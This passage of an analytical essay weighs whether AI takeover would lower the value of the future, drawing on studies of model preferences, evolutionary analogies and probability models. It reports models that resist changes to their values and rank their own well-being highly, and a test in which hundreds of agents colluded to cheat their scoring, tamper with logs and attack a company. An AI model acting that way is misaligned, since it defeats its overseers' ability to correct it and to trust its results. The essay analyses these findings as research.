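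Davidson's main worry about his own argument is that training is changing. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, where a program checks the result and nobody rewards kindness. He suggests this could produce drives to make progress minute by minute, use resources well, and avoid anything not strictly necessary for the task. An AI that kept these drives after taking over might use the universe in a way that people would find almost worthless. He still expects some kindness to survive from the rest of the training, and thinks such systems would waste much of the future but also create a great deal of value.

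### Measuring what models prefer

Davidson judges today's models by how they come across. Several groups have tried to measure their preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions of the world and asked which they would prefer. They drew the pairs from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

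P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes each have a variance of 1 and their averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences (choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. In open-ended questions, they picked the outcome with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

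Some of their findings bear on what an AI civilisation might be like. Larger models had more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on similar data. Most larger models disliked gaining power by coercion. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which is worrying because some of those values were bad. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

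The figure of ten lives is a less reliable measure of bias than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, where a measures how steeply utility rises with the number of lives. If a is the same for both countries, an exchange rate of ten means that the model's preference for Japan is as strong as its preference for saving ten Americans over saving one. If a were half as large, the same preference for Japan would imply an exchange rate of a hundred. A huge exchange rate can therefore come from a modest bias in a model that assigns nearly the same utility to saving one life as to saving ten.

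Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences depend on what a model is doing. They had five models choose among 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the least stable areas included human life, animal welfare and the model's own preservation. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, a difference that could change a rate of ten American lives to about four or twenty-five.

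When Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

This experiment has problems too. The 2.47 figure is the shift between the two most extreme of five contexts, and the typical shift between any two was about 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. A ghostwriter would also give different answers in a school essay and a Reddit post without changing her mind.

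Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, look for a different kind of inconsistency. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven steadily better versions of an outcome. A ladder might run from a slightly cleaner river to a fully restored one. Models then chose between each version and each of the same 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers the slightly cleaner river to a pay rise should also prefer the fully restored river to the pay rise. A set of seven choices passed if the model never became less likely to choose the river as it got cleaner.

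Only 59.5% of the sets passed, on average across 16 model configurations, even though the models identified the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. Size didn't reliably help, but letting a model reason before it answered often did:

| GPT-5.4 version | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
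| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is too strict because one small dip is enough to fail, so a model that mostly responds sensibly can score badly. It is also too lenient because a model that gives the same answer at every step passes, even if it detects no improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its results were unusually flat, so some of its apparent coherence may be indifference. It also wrote the ladders, which might have given it an advantage, although Ajayi and colleagues used people and a different model to check them.

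Other researchers report more stability. In an experiment in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt moderately changed how models described their values but hardly affected their choices between actions that expressed different values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, but also treats the prompt and the model's reasoning as causes of the values the model expresses. These results are compatible with those of Trhlik and colleagues if models have a stable general outlook but unstable views about particular trade-offs.

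The stable part looks recognisably human, which gives Davidson some support. The models reliably rank saving lives above making money, and they rank nuclear war near the bottom. The unstable part matters more if value is fragile, meaning that small differences between values lead to very different futures.

### Retraining and self-revision

An AI civilisation would keep training new systems, so how training affects preferences also matters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on survey questions that divide American social groups, then tried to undo the resulting preferences. In one experiment they made eleven versions of the same model, some of which nearly always gave the typical Democrat's answer and some the typical Republican's.

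The result depended on the training method. When Liu and colleagues trained the models to imitate a roughly even mixture of answers, all eleven became balanced. When they used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, an even mixture changed the models little, and an extreme model became balanced only with a clear majority of opposing answers. When the training included a form of reinforcement learning, some of the models stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture.

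The order of training mattered too. An intervention applied only while the models were answering flipped 58% of answers in models that had been neutral throughout, but 2% in models that had leaned Republican throughout. When Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the output of larger ones, the smaller models acquired the larger ones' preferences, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. An AI civilisation could pass its values on to its successors in the same way, without anyone intending it. But these models had at most about eight billion parameters and were answering multiple-choice questions, so it's hard to say how far the findings apply to the deepest aims of a much more capable system.

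Training can also change values by accident. According to *VISA* (2026), a model's measured values can shift sharply when developers train it only on factual material. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models learned to write insecure computer code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In one of these, Dickson found such answers only 0.68% of the time across nine models, but that was about ten times the 0.07% rate without the training, and nobody had trained the models to be malicious.

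Learning a new description of what it is can change a model's stated preferences, even if the description doesn't mention any goals. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models that learned a new description became more likely to reject changes to whatever they now identified with and to approve of copying themselves. They stated these preferences in imagined scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would act on them.

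If an AI took control, it might also revise itself. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, and Stroganov told it to make itself happier, to make itself better, or to do whatever it liked, depending on the experiment. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through repeated revision, in one case for more than a hundred rounds.

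The models may not have been reflecting, so this result doesn't establish that good values survive reflection. GPT-4o, which produced the longest run, mostly swapped one grand adjective for another ("Enhanced" became "Unbounded") and described each change as a major improvement. Two Claude models stopped after at most ten rounds, usually because they could find no evidence that further changes would help. Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved. He also left the underlying models unchanged, so their training may have kept producing the same values, a constraint that an AI able to retrain itself would not have.

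In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents that could update their own values as they worked ended up performing more alike than agents with fixed values. The gap between the best and worst shrank to about a third of its former size. This is weak evidence that their values converged, since agents with quite different aims can be equally good at programming.

### How models behave when they act

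In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) relies more on behaviour than on stated preferences. He says current models "appear to be genuinely ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of user interactions" and sees no empirical reason to think that this is an elaborate deception.

Six months later, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes what three outside researchers learned about the attack in six days at OpenAI. One of the three was Greenblatt, whose reply to Barnett appears above. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging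 Face*, an account of the findings from the Argentine university UNDEF, says that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that 700 of them joined the attack.

Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. An extract in the *Brief independent investigation* discussion on LessWrong shows that at least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious. A commenter there praised the refusal but criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms on the investigators.

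The incident doesn't contradict Barnett's claim as he worded it, because these weren't ordinary user interactions. Someone who handled a million customers' money honestly, then stole from the first one who left the safe open, would still have been honest in the vast majority of cases. The rare occasions when an agent could gain a lot by breaking the rules matter far more for judging a takeover than the common ones when it couldn't. About 58% of the agents joined the attack on this occasion, but they were reading each other's messages, so this was closer to one collective decision than to 700 separate ones.

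It is also evidence against Barnett's second claim, that there is no empirical basis for suspecting deception, because the agents tried to deceive the system that was evaluating them. They seem to have done so for a test score, which is rather different from pretending to be good for years while waiting for a chance to take over. Davidson expects automated training to produce single-minded pursuit of a task, and their behaviour looks more like that. If so, it is weak evidence about whether they would be cruel with power, but it lends some support to his less hopeful picture, in which capable systems use the universe for something pointless.

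Other assessments are more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, and says that a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the methods Anthropic used for an earlier model, gives three reasons to doubt such findings. A model may not write down all its reasoning, it may realise it is being tested, and the models that help to evaluate it come largely from the same family and may miss the same problems. The critique argues that some of the conclusions about Opus 4.8 are too confident, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

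Chat behaviour may be an especially poor guide to how an AI system would act in other settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

### What people do with their resources

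People's generosity is easier to observe than a model's, because they give away things they could have kept. Americans give roughly 2% of national income to charity, much of it to churches, universities and local causes. The very rich don't generally give away a large share either. By *Forbes*'s estimates, most of the 400 richest Americans have so far given less than 5% of their wealth. (How people treat other animals is further evidence about what they do with power.)

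These figures fit Barnett's view that people with aligned AI would mostly spend their wealth on themselves. But if Greenblatt is right about deliberate altruists, average giving is the wrong thing to measure. The average is the same whether everyone gives 2% or 2% of people give everything, but only the second society contains anyone who would want to fill a galaxy with happy lives.

Current giving is also a poor guide to what people would do with a galaxy. Someone who earns $50,000 and gives away $1,000 needs most of the rest, whereas nobody could use more than a tiny fraction of a galaxy for personal comfort. Billionaires are the closest test we have, and they don't suggest that people automatically become generous once they have more than they can spend. But many billionaires plan to give later, and money still brings them status and influence, which a secure ruler would already have.

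Surveys provide limited evidence about whether people would regard an AI civilisation as a worthy successor. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5%. The questionnaire gave human extinction as its example of such an outcome, so the answers don't show what these researchers would think of an extinction that left a flourishing AI civilisation behind. Polls that ask the public how much they worry about extinction have the same limitation.

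### Secure power, greater intelligence and cosmic time

Neither humans nor AI systems have ever held absolute, secure power. Developers could retrain or switch off every model in these experiments, and none of the models stood to gain anything by choosing one imaginary outcome over another. Even dictators have had to worry about rivals, illness and old age. Security could make an agent kinder, as Davidson suggests, because it would no longer need to harm anyone to get what it wanted, but security could also remove the agent's only reason for behaving well. We can't learn which effect it would have from agents who are still insecure, and it would be reckless to give one absolute power to find out.

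Greater intelligence might change values too. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made most models more consistent, so a far more intelligent system might resolve all the contradictions in its preferences, but it could do so in different ways. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 reflected until it gave the same answer in every context, it might value a human life above the preservation of an AI's values, as it does in most contexts now, or below it, as it usually does in school essays. It is also hard to predict how human values would change. Davidson notes that a thousand years ago people might have said that only God was good, and that this view didn't survive scientific and intellectual progress. He thinks similar upheavals could transform both human and AI values.

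The longest of Stroganov's experiments lasted 101 rounds. Suppose a value survived a hundred rounds of revision, with the same chance of disappearing in each. A 3% chance per round would be just about compatible with this result, because the value would last a hundred rounds nearly 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). At that rate, its chance of lasting a thousand rounds would be less than one in a trillion. A civilisation that lasted a billion years would have time for vastly more revisions than that, and they might change the minds themselves as well as their instructions.

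## What mass extinctions and human dominance over other primates can show

Natural history includes cases in which one group of animals gave way to another and the consequences unfolded over tens of millions of years. Vasco Grilo, who writes on effective altruism and animal welfare, raised two in February 2026, in the discussion of Barnett's January post. After a commenter said that the vast majority of people would expect AI takeover to lower the value of the universe, Grilo asked whether the dinosaurs would have argued that their extinction was bad, although it may have helped mammals, and eventually humans, to emerge. He also asked whether most other primates would have argued against humans taking over.

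His questions invite two inferences. The first is that human objections to AI takeover may be biased and deserve little weight, because dinosaurs and apes would also have objected to losing their place, whatever came next. The second is that if losing the dinosaurs led to something better, losing human control might too.

Human bias against AI takeover isn't by itself evidence that takeover would be good. Suppose a dinosaur that could argue would certainly have objected to its extinction, whether its successors were going to be wonderful or worthless. Its objection is then no evidence either way, so someone who gave wonderful successors a 50% chance before hearing it should still give them 50% afterwards. Approval from the winners isn't evidence either. A mammal would have welcomed the asteroid, and AI systems that ran the world after a takeover might well approve of it.

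An objection can be both self-interested and correct. A tenant who complains that her boiler leaks carbon monoxide has a strong interest in the matter, but testing the air will show whether she is right. Much of the case against takeover can likewise be tested independently of who makes it. For example, the truth of Greenblatt's claim that altruists would create most of the value in the future doesn't depend on Greenblatt being human. Humans are also less predictable judges than Grilo's dinosaurs. Moravec and Shiller argued in favour of their own species' replacement, so human opinion depends on more than self-interest.

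The inference about outcomes is harder to assess, because it depends on what the extinction of the dinosaurs actually changed.

### The end-Cretaceous extinction

Sixty-six million years ago, an asteroid struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. More than 75% of species died out, according to Science in the Classroom's *Did the dinosaur extinction lead to the evolution of larger mammals?*, an annotated edition of a 2019 paper by Tyler Lyson and colleagues. The only dinosaurs to survive were birds, which today have more species than mammals.

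Mammals nearly died out as well. Researchers at the University of Bath (2016) compared fossils from western North America from two million years before the impact to 300,000 years after it, and found that over 93% of the known mammal species had disappeared. Halliday, Upchurch and Goswami (2016), in *Eutherians experienced elevated evolutionary rates*, estimate that fewer than ten lineages of placental mammals, the group that includes mice, whales and humans, survived. One researcher interviewed in EARTH Magazine's *Mammals hit harder than thought by end-Cretaceous extinction* thinks that luck mattered more than being the best adapted in determining which species later dominated different regions. A slightly larger asteroid might have left no placental mammals to benefit from the extinction.

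Mammals had already evolved many ways of life before the dinosaurs died out, though hardly any had grown large. *Patterns of mammalian jaw ecomorphological disparity during the Mesozoic/Cenozoic transition* lists swimming, digging and gliding mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs, as well as a badger-sized carnivore called *Repenomamus*, one fossil of which has the remains of a young dinosaur in its stomach. Palaeontologists used to think that mammals had spent the whole age of dinosaurs as small, unspecialised animals. *Resolving the relationships of Paleocene placental mammals* still describes most of them as small insect-eaters, followed after the impact by the first large plant-eaters and specialised carnivores, and later by animals that could glide, fly or live entirely in water.

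Lyson and colleagues traced the recovery over the first million years after the impact in a single stretch of Colorado rock. Halliday and colleagues found that the bodies of placental mammals and their close relatives changed about three times faster in the first five million years after the extinction than before it. *Brawn before bite in endemic Asian eutherian mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Tseng, Li and Ting, 2026) describes what came later.

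| Time after the impact | State of the mammals |
|---|---|
| 100,000 years | Number of kinds in Colorado has doubled, and the largest are nearly as heavy as before |
| 300,000 years | Largest are about three times heavier, with more specialised diets |
| 700,000 years | More large species appear, at about the same time as the first plants of the bean family |
| About 10 million years | Many modern orders appear, and brains begin to show more complex processing of the senses |
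| 66 million years | One species has built a civilisation |

Most of this evidence comes from North America, which has about 80% of the known land sites that record the recovery. Only 3% are in Asia. Tseng and colleagues therefore scanned 200 teeth from 37 species that lived in South China during the first ten million years. The teeth varied most in size early on, but their shapes diversified only towards the end of the period. Mammals in North America also changed in size first, growing larger well before they developed more complex brains.

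How long the recovery took therefore depends on which outcome one values. The number of species recovered in less than a million years. But if the extinction was worthwhile because it led to beings who can do science and care about each other's welfare, the benefit took much longer to arrive. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so more than 99.5% of the time since the impact passed before our species existed.

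### Whether the extinction redirected evolution or changed its timing

The asteroid's long-run effect depends on what would have happened if it had missed. Something like humans might have evolved anyway, in which case the extinction changed only the timing. Or the extinction might have sent evolution down a path it would never otherwise have taken, in which case the difference has already lasted 66 million years.

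The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that mass extinctions redirect evolution permanently. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the history of life to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, and replaying it. As *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* explains, Gould saw no obvious way in which the Cambrian animals that left descendants were superior to those that didn't, so he compared mass extinctions to lotteries. One Cambrian animal, *Pikaia*, was a small swimmer that may have been related to the ancestors of all vertebrates. If conditions had been slightly different and *Pikaia* had died out, Gould thought, there might have been no fish, dinosaurs or people, and unfamiliar animals might have taken their place. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes his doubt that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever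 evolve again" in a million replays.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist who studied the Cambrian animals, uses convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in different lineages, to argue the opposite. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, points out that the poisonous frogs of Madagascar closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics but evolved separately. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs related to birds. Before dinosaurs dominated the land, other reptiles had already evolved much the same shapes. Palaeontologists mistook one of these reptiles, *Shuvosaurus*, for a dinosaur, and may have made the same mistake with many isolated teeth. Conway Morris concludes that natural selection has surprisingly few good options and that something very like a dinosaur was always likely to evolve.

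Conway Morris's examples are better evidence about dinosaurs than about civilisations. The reptiles that came to resemble dinosaurs were fairly close relatives of them, and he notes that walking on two legs and having feather-like coverings prepared several dinosaurs for flight. Australia's mammals evolved in isolation for tens of millions of years and produced marsupial versions of the wolf and the mole, but no technological species. As far as we know, technological intelligence has evolved only once, which is compatible with civilisation being either almost inevitable given enough time or a fluke.

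Biologists can replay evolution directly if they use organisms that reproduce quickly. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes how Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in February 1988, all from the same genetic type and in identical flasks. Every day, researchers in his laboratory move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, they freeze a sample, which they can later revive to rerun the experiment from that point.

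In many respects the populations evolved alike. But the liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present, and after more than 30,000 generations one population began to eat it. Lenski's group thawed earlier samples of that population and let them evolve again. Bacteria from later samples were more likely to evolve the ability, which suggested that some earlier mutation had made it easier to acquire. The group took this as evidence for Gould's view.

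Conway Morris grants that the citrate mutation was an accident but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can already eat citrate, and wild *E. coli* can acquire the ability by picking up small loops of DNA. Microbes will therefore soon eat available citrate whether or not one laboratory population evolves to do so.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that the result didn't depend on an earlier mutation. When they gave another strain of *E. coli*, K-12, nothing to eat but citrate, it evolved the ability within 12 to 100 generations. The bacterium's citrate transporter brings in a molecule with six carbon atoms and expels one with four, such as succinate. K-12 can take the succinate back in, but Lenski's strain, known as B, can't because it has a broken gene. B therefore needed one change to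 switch the transporter on in the presence of oxygen and another to get around the broken gene. Minnich and Hovde put the combined probability at about 1 in 10¹⁴ per cell. They estimate that about 10¹⁴ cells had lived by the time it happened, so roughly one success would be expected by chance.

Lenski and others reply that experiments where citrate is the only food are weak evidence about flasks that also contain glucose. But even if Minnich and Hovde are right about the genetics, this only slightly weakens Gould's argument. By their own account, no other population acquired the ability in the next twenty years, so an extremely rare accident has kept otherwise similar flasks different for decades. Gould used "contingency" both for unpredictable events and for outcomes that depend on earlier events, and Minnich and Hovde's calculation is evidence only against dependence on earlier mutations.

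Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) review laboratory and field evidence in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* and find that chance history and natural selection both matter. According to the review's summary, repeatable outcomes are common in the laboratory if they are defined broadly, for instance by which genes change rather than by the exact mutation. Jonathan Losos says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that adding more examples to either side of the debate no longer helps much, and that biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others. A more recent bacterial study reports both repeated outcomes and a role for chance history in its title, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency*.

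Whether AI takeover would change the outcome also depends on how broadly the outcome is described. Many different starting points might lead to a civilisation that settles the galaxy. A civilisation whose members have lives worth living is a narrower outcome, and if value is fragile, the outcomes that matter may be narrower still. Two civilisations could therefore develop similar technology and still differ greatly in value.

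Neither Gould's view nor Conway Morris's, taken to its extreme, helps someone who wants to prevent takeover for the sake of the far future. If civilisations are as contingent as Gould thought animals were, a takeover could change everything permanently, but we might be no more able to predict how than an observer in the Cambrian would have been to pick out *Pikaia*. If civilisations converge as reliably as Conway Morris's frogs, a takeover will make little difference in the long run, because the futures with and without it will grow alike.

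The bacteria also show that a known defect at the start can make a later difference predictable. A biologist who knew in 1988 that strain B had a broken gene, and what the gene did, could have predicted that B would take longer than K-12 to evolve the ability to live on citrate, although nobody could have said which flask would overcome the defect or when. Minnich and Hovde think that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have evolved this ability quickly. If we knew that an AI system lacked something a good civilisation needs, such as any concern for whether others suffer, we could make the same kind of prediction about its future. The prediction would hold as long as the system's successors didn't acquire the missing concern.

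### Humans and other primates

Unlike the species that the asteroid wiped out, most other primate species still exist, but they live with whatever humans decide. The primates' situation in Grilo's question therefore resembles a takeover in which humans survive without power. Bostrom has made a similar comparison, observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

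Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected historical figures on what happens to other species when a much more intelligent one appears. About half the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out within a few tens of thousands of years of humans arriving, though a changing climate may have contributed. If species now at risk disappear, about 16% of all mammal species could die out within a century. But the seven other species of great ape have caused no extinctions that he knows of. Averaged over all eight great ape species, the share of megafauna lost per intelligent species falls from 50% to about 6%, and averaged over roughly 450 primate species, it falls to about 0.1%.

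The lower averages suggest that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Chimpanzees, for example, are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. After a takeover, however, AI systems would already have control, so humans, rather than orangutans, are the relevant precedent for what comes next.

Humans have done great harm to most other primates. In 2017 the primatologist Alejandro Estrada and colleagues estimated that about 60% of primate species were at risk of extinction and about 75% had shrinking populations. Perhaps a million chimpanzees lived in Africa in 1900, and at most a few hundred thousand do now. People wanted timber, farmland and meat, and they seldom held back for the chimpanzees' sake, though they rarely set out to destroy them.

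People do make some sacrifices for other primates. The larger ape charities each spend many times $100,000 a year, which is about a billionth of world output. Decades of protection have helped mountain gorillas increase from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over a thousand. An AI civilisation that cared about humans as little as we care about gorillas might therefore keep some of us alive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* compares such an outcome to the conservation of giant pandas, and still counts it as an existential catastrophe if the future as a whole is worth almost nothing.

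Survival can also mean becoming something else. There are a few hundred thousand wolves in the world and hundreds of millions of dogs, so as a lineage wolves did very well out of humans. But it's hard to believe that the wolves of 20,000 years ago, if they could have understood the choice, would have agreed to have descendants as different from them as pugs.

Human dominance, then, was bad for most other primates by their own interests, and they would have been right to object. Whether it was good from an impartial perspective is much less clear, because that requires weighing the lives of eight billion people against everything else humans do, including farming. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that livestock make up about 60% of the world's mammals by weight, humans about 36%, and wild mammals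 4%.

Roughly 30 billion land animals are on farms at any one time, nearly four for every person. If the average person's life is good and the average farmed animal's life is bad, the total for both groups is negative when a year of a farmed animal's life is more than about a quarter as bad as a year of human life is good (8 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.27). A chicken probably feels less than a person does, but many chickens live in crowded sheds and grow so fast that they struggle to walk, so people who study the question can reasonably disagree about whether the total is negative. A full total would also include wild animals. Human expansion has reduced their numbers, which is a loss if their lives are mostly good and a gain if they mostly suffer.

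Grilo's analogy works best if human dominance has been good overall, because then the apes' objection was mistaken from an impartial point of view. If the harm from animal farming outweighs the good in human lives, the apes were right both impartially and from their own point of view, and the precedent counts against trusting a more powerful successor. Defenders of human dominance can answer that its main benefits are still to come, when people abandon factory farming and fill the galaxy with good lives. But this answer depends on the human-guided future being valuable and likely, which is a reason to want to protect it.

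### How far the analogies carry over to AI

Even if the mammals and the humans were improvements, they are a small and biased sample. Suppose an asteroid wiped out the dominant animals on each of a hundred planets. If only one planet later developed a civilisation, everyone who asked whether the extinction was good would live there and owe their existence to it. If ninety did, everyone who asked would still owe their existence to an extinction. We would observe that our own mass extinction eventually led to us in either case, so this isn't evidence of how often extinctions turn out well. Earth also went through at least four earlier mass extinctions, and after each one, another occurred before any civilisation developed.

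The displaced animals also had less to lose in the long run. Dinosaurs lived on Earth for more than 160 million years without showing any sign of developing science or leaving the planet. If they had no prospect of civilisation, an impartial judge would have found little in their future to weigh against ours. Humans already have a civilisation, and people who worry about takeover think it could achieve far more. Even if the many extinctions humans have caused did little harm to the long-run future, they are weak evidence that human extinction at the hands of AI would also do little harm, because none of those species was close to settling other stars.

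No one chose the dinosaurs' successors. The mammals that took over the land happened to survive the asteroid. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to train a system on and which behaviour to reward. This could make an AI successor better than a random one, and Freitas-Groff mentions it as a reason why the record of humans and other animals might overstate the danger. Humans can also test a successor before giving it power, or refuse to build one they don't trust. Since we have some control over the choice, the mammals' good fortune is a poor argument for leaving it to luck.

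The analogies show that the world can still have value after a dominant group is gone, and that the group's members may be unable to imagine what comes next. An intelligent dinosaur would have been wrong to call a world without dinosaurs worthless, so people should be less confident that any world without humans would be worthless. But the argument against takeover requires only the much weaker claim that an AI civilisation would probably be worth less than a human one.

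### Who would fill the gap after human extinction

If evolution produced one civilisation after a mass extinction, it might produce another. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more than 50% likely that another species would develop high intelligence, culture and technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no such species appeared, or if all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would affect who occupies the region more than whether anyone does.

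MacAskill suggests that this could reduce the value of preventing extinction by about 75%. One can get this figure by letting p be the chance that another Earth species rebuilds civilisation, and q the chance that aliens arrive if it doesn't. The region stays empty only if both fail, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). With p and q both at 50%, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If each replacement civilisation would be worth R, the expected value of what follows human extinction is

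F = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)] × R = 0.75R

and the value of preventing extinction is H − F, where H is still the value of the human-guided future. The following table sets H at 100.

| Value of a replacement civilisation (R) | Expected value after extinction (F) | Value of preventing extinction (H − F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 133 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 150 | −50 |

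If all civilisations are equally good, preventing extinction is worth 25 instead of 100, which is MacAskill's 75% reduction. It is still worth doing unless the replacements would be more than about a third better than humanity. So someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future has to believe both that a civilisation is better than none and that the replacements wouldn't be much better than ours.

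The result depends on whether Gould or Conway Morris was right. If Gould was right about intelligence and p is 10%, the region stays empty 45% of the time, and preventing extinction is worth 45 when all civilisations are equally good. If civilisation is nearly inevitable and p is 90%, preventing extinction is worth 5. MacAskill adds that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's habitability, which is a reason to lower p. Nobody has detected an alien civilisation, so his estimate for aliens draws on theoretical models of how civilisations spread.

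A replacement would also start late. If it took another 66 million years to evolve, and galaxies remain usable for ten billion years, the delay would reduce the total by less than 1%. That loss is small by the standards of Bostrom's argument, though aliens might claim some of the region in the meantime.

Barnett's asteroid, unlike the real one, leaves no room for a replacement. An ordinary extinction, from a pandemic for example, might leave other mammals alive and the stars open to whoever came next. AI takeover would probably leave no such opening. The AI systems would already be here, and if they wanted to expand they could do so at once. MacAskill expects that they would plausibly keep aliens out of our region, and they would have little reason to let raccoons or crows build a rival civilisation on Earth. (The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power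 ruling Earth's civilisation would meet expanding aliens within roughly a billion years, so it couldn't exclude them for ever.)

The 75% reduction therefore doesn't apply to takeover, where the loss is H − A, with A the value of the AI future. Suppose human, re-evolved and alien civilisations are each worth 100. A pandemic that kills everyone then loses 25 in expectation, while a takeover by AI systems whose civilisation is worth 40 loses 60. On these assumptions, takeover is worse than extinction whenever the AI civilisation is worth less than 75, because it prevents a future that would be better in expectation. This reverses the usual comparison, in which takeover looks less bad than an asteroid because some civilisation still survives to settle space. But if the AI civilisation is also worth 100, takeover loses nothing in the long run, while the pandemic still loses 25.

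MacAskill thinks this creates a problem for people who doubt that we can predict the far future but make an exception for extinction. They can say that some civilisation is better than none without predicting anything more specific. But to oppose takeover on long-run grounds, they have to predict that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason for them to make that prediction but refuse to judge whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better future.

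One reply is that AI-guided futures would differ from human ones far more than American-led futures would differ from Chinese-led ones. MacAskill answers that human-guided futures probably vary dramatically in value too. The difference could also be larger without being predictable. Specific information about the successor, like what the biologist knew about strain B, would help predict it.

We have some evidence about what humanity's possible replacements would value, and it differs between them. A mammal that rebuilt civilisation, such as the raccoon, would almost certainly feel pain, raise its young and live in groups, so there is some reason to expect it to care about the sorts of things humans care about. AI systems have no such ancestry, but they learn from human writing, and their developers try to make them kind. These differences are a reason not to assume that every replacement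 would be equally good. Someone could reasonably expect a great deal from a civilisation of raccoons and much less from AIs that had seized power from their makers.

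## How long a difference lasts in simple probability models

Preventing an AI takeover would do little for the far future if humans lost control soon afterwards, even if a human-guided future would be better than one run by AI systems. Simple probability models can show how much this possibility matters. The main positions appear in a short exchange in the comments on Barnett's January 2026 post.

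### Near-equality and delay

Barnett wrote that losing humanity to AI would be a short-term disaster but not an astronomical one. David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, replied that this is true only if the futures with and without that loss would differ in value by less than one part in a billion. He thought the true limit was more like one part in 10⁵⁴.

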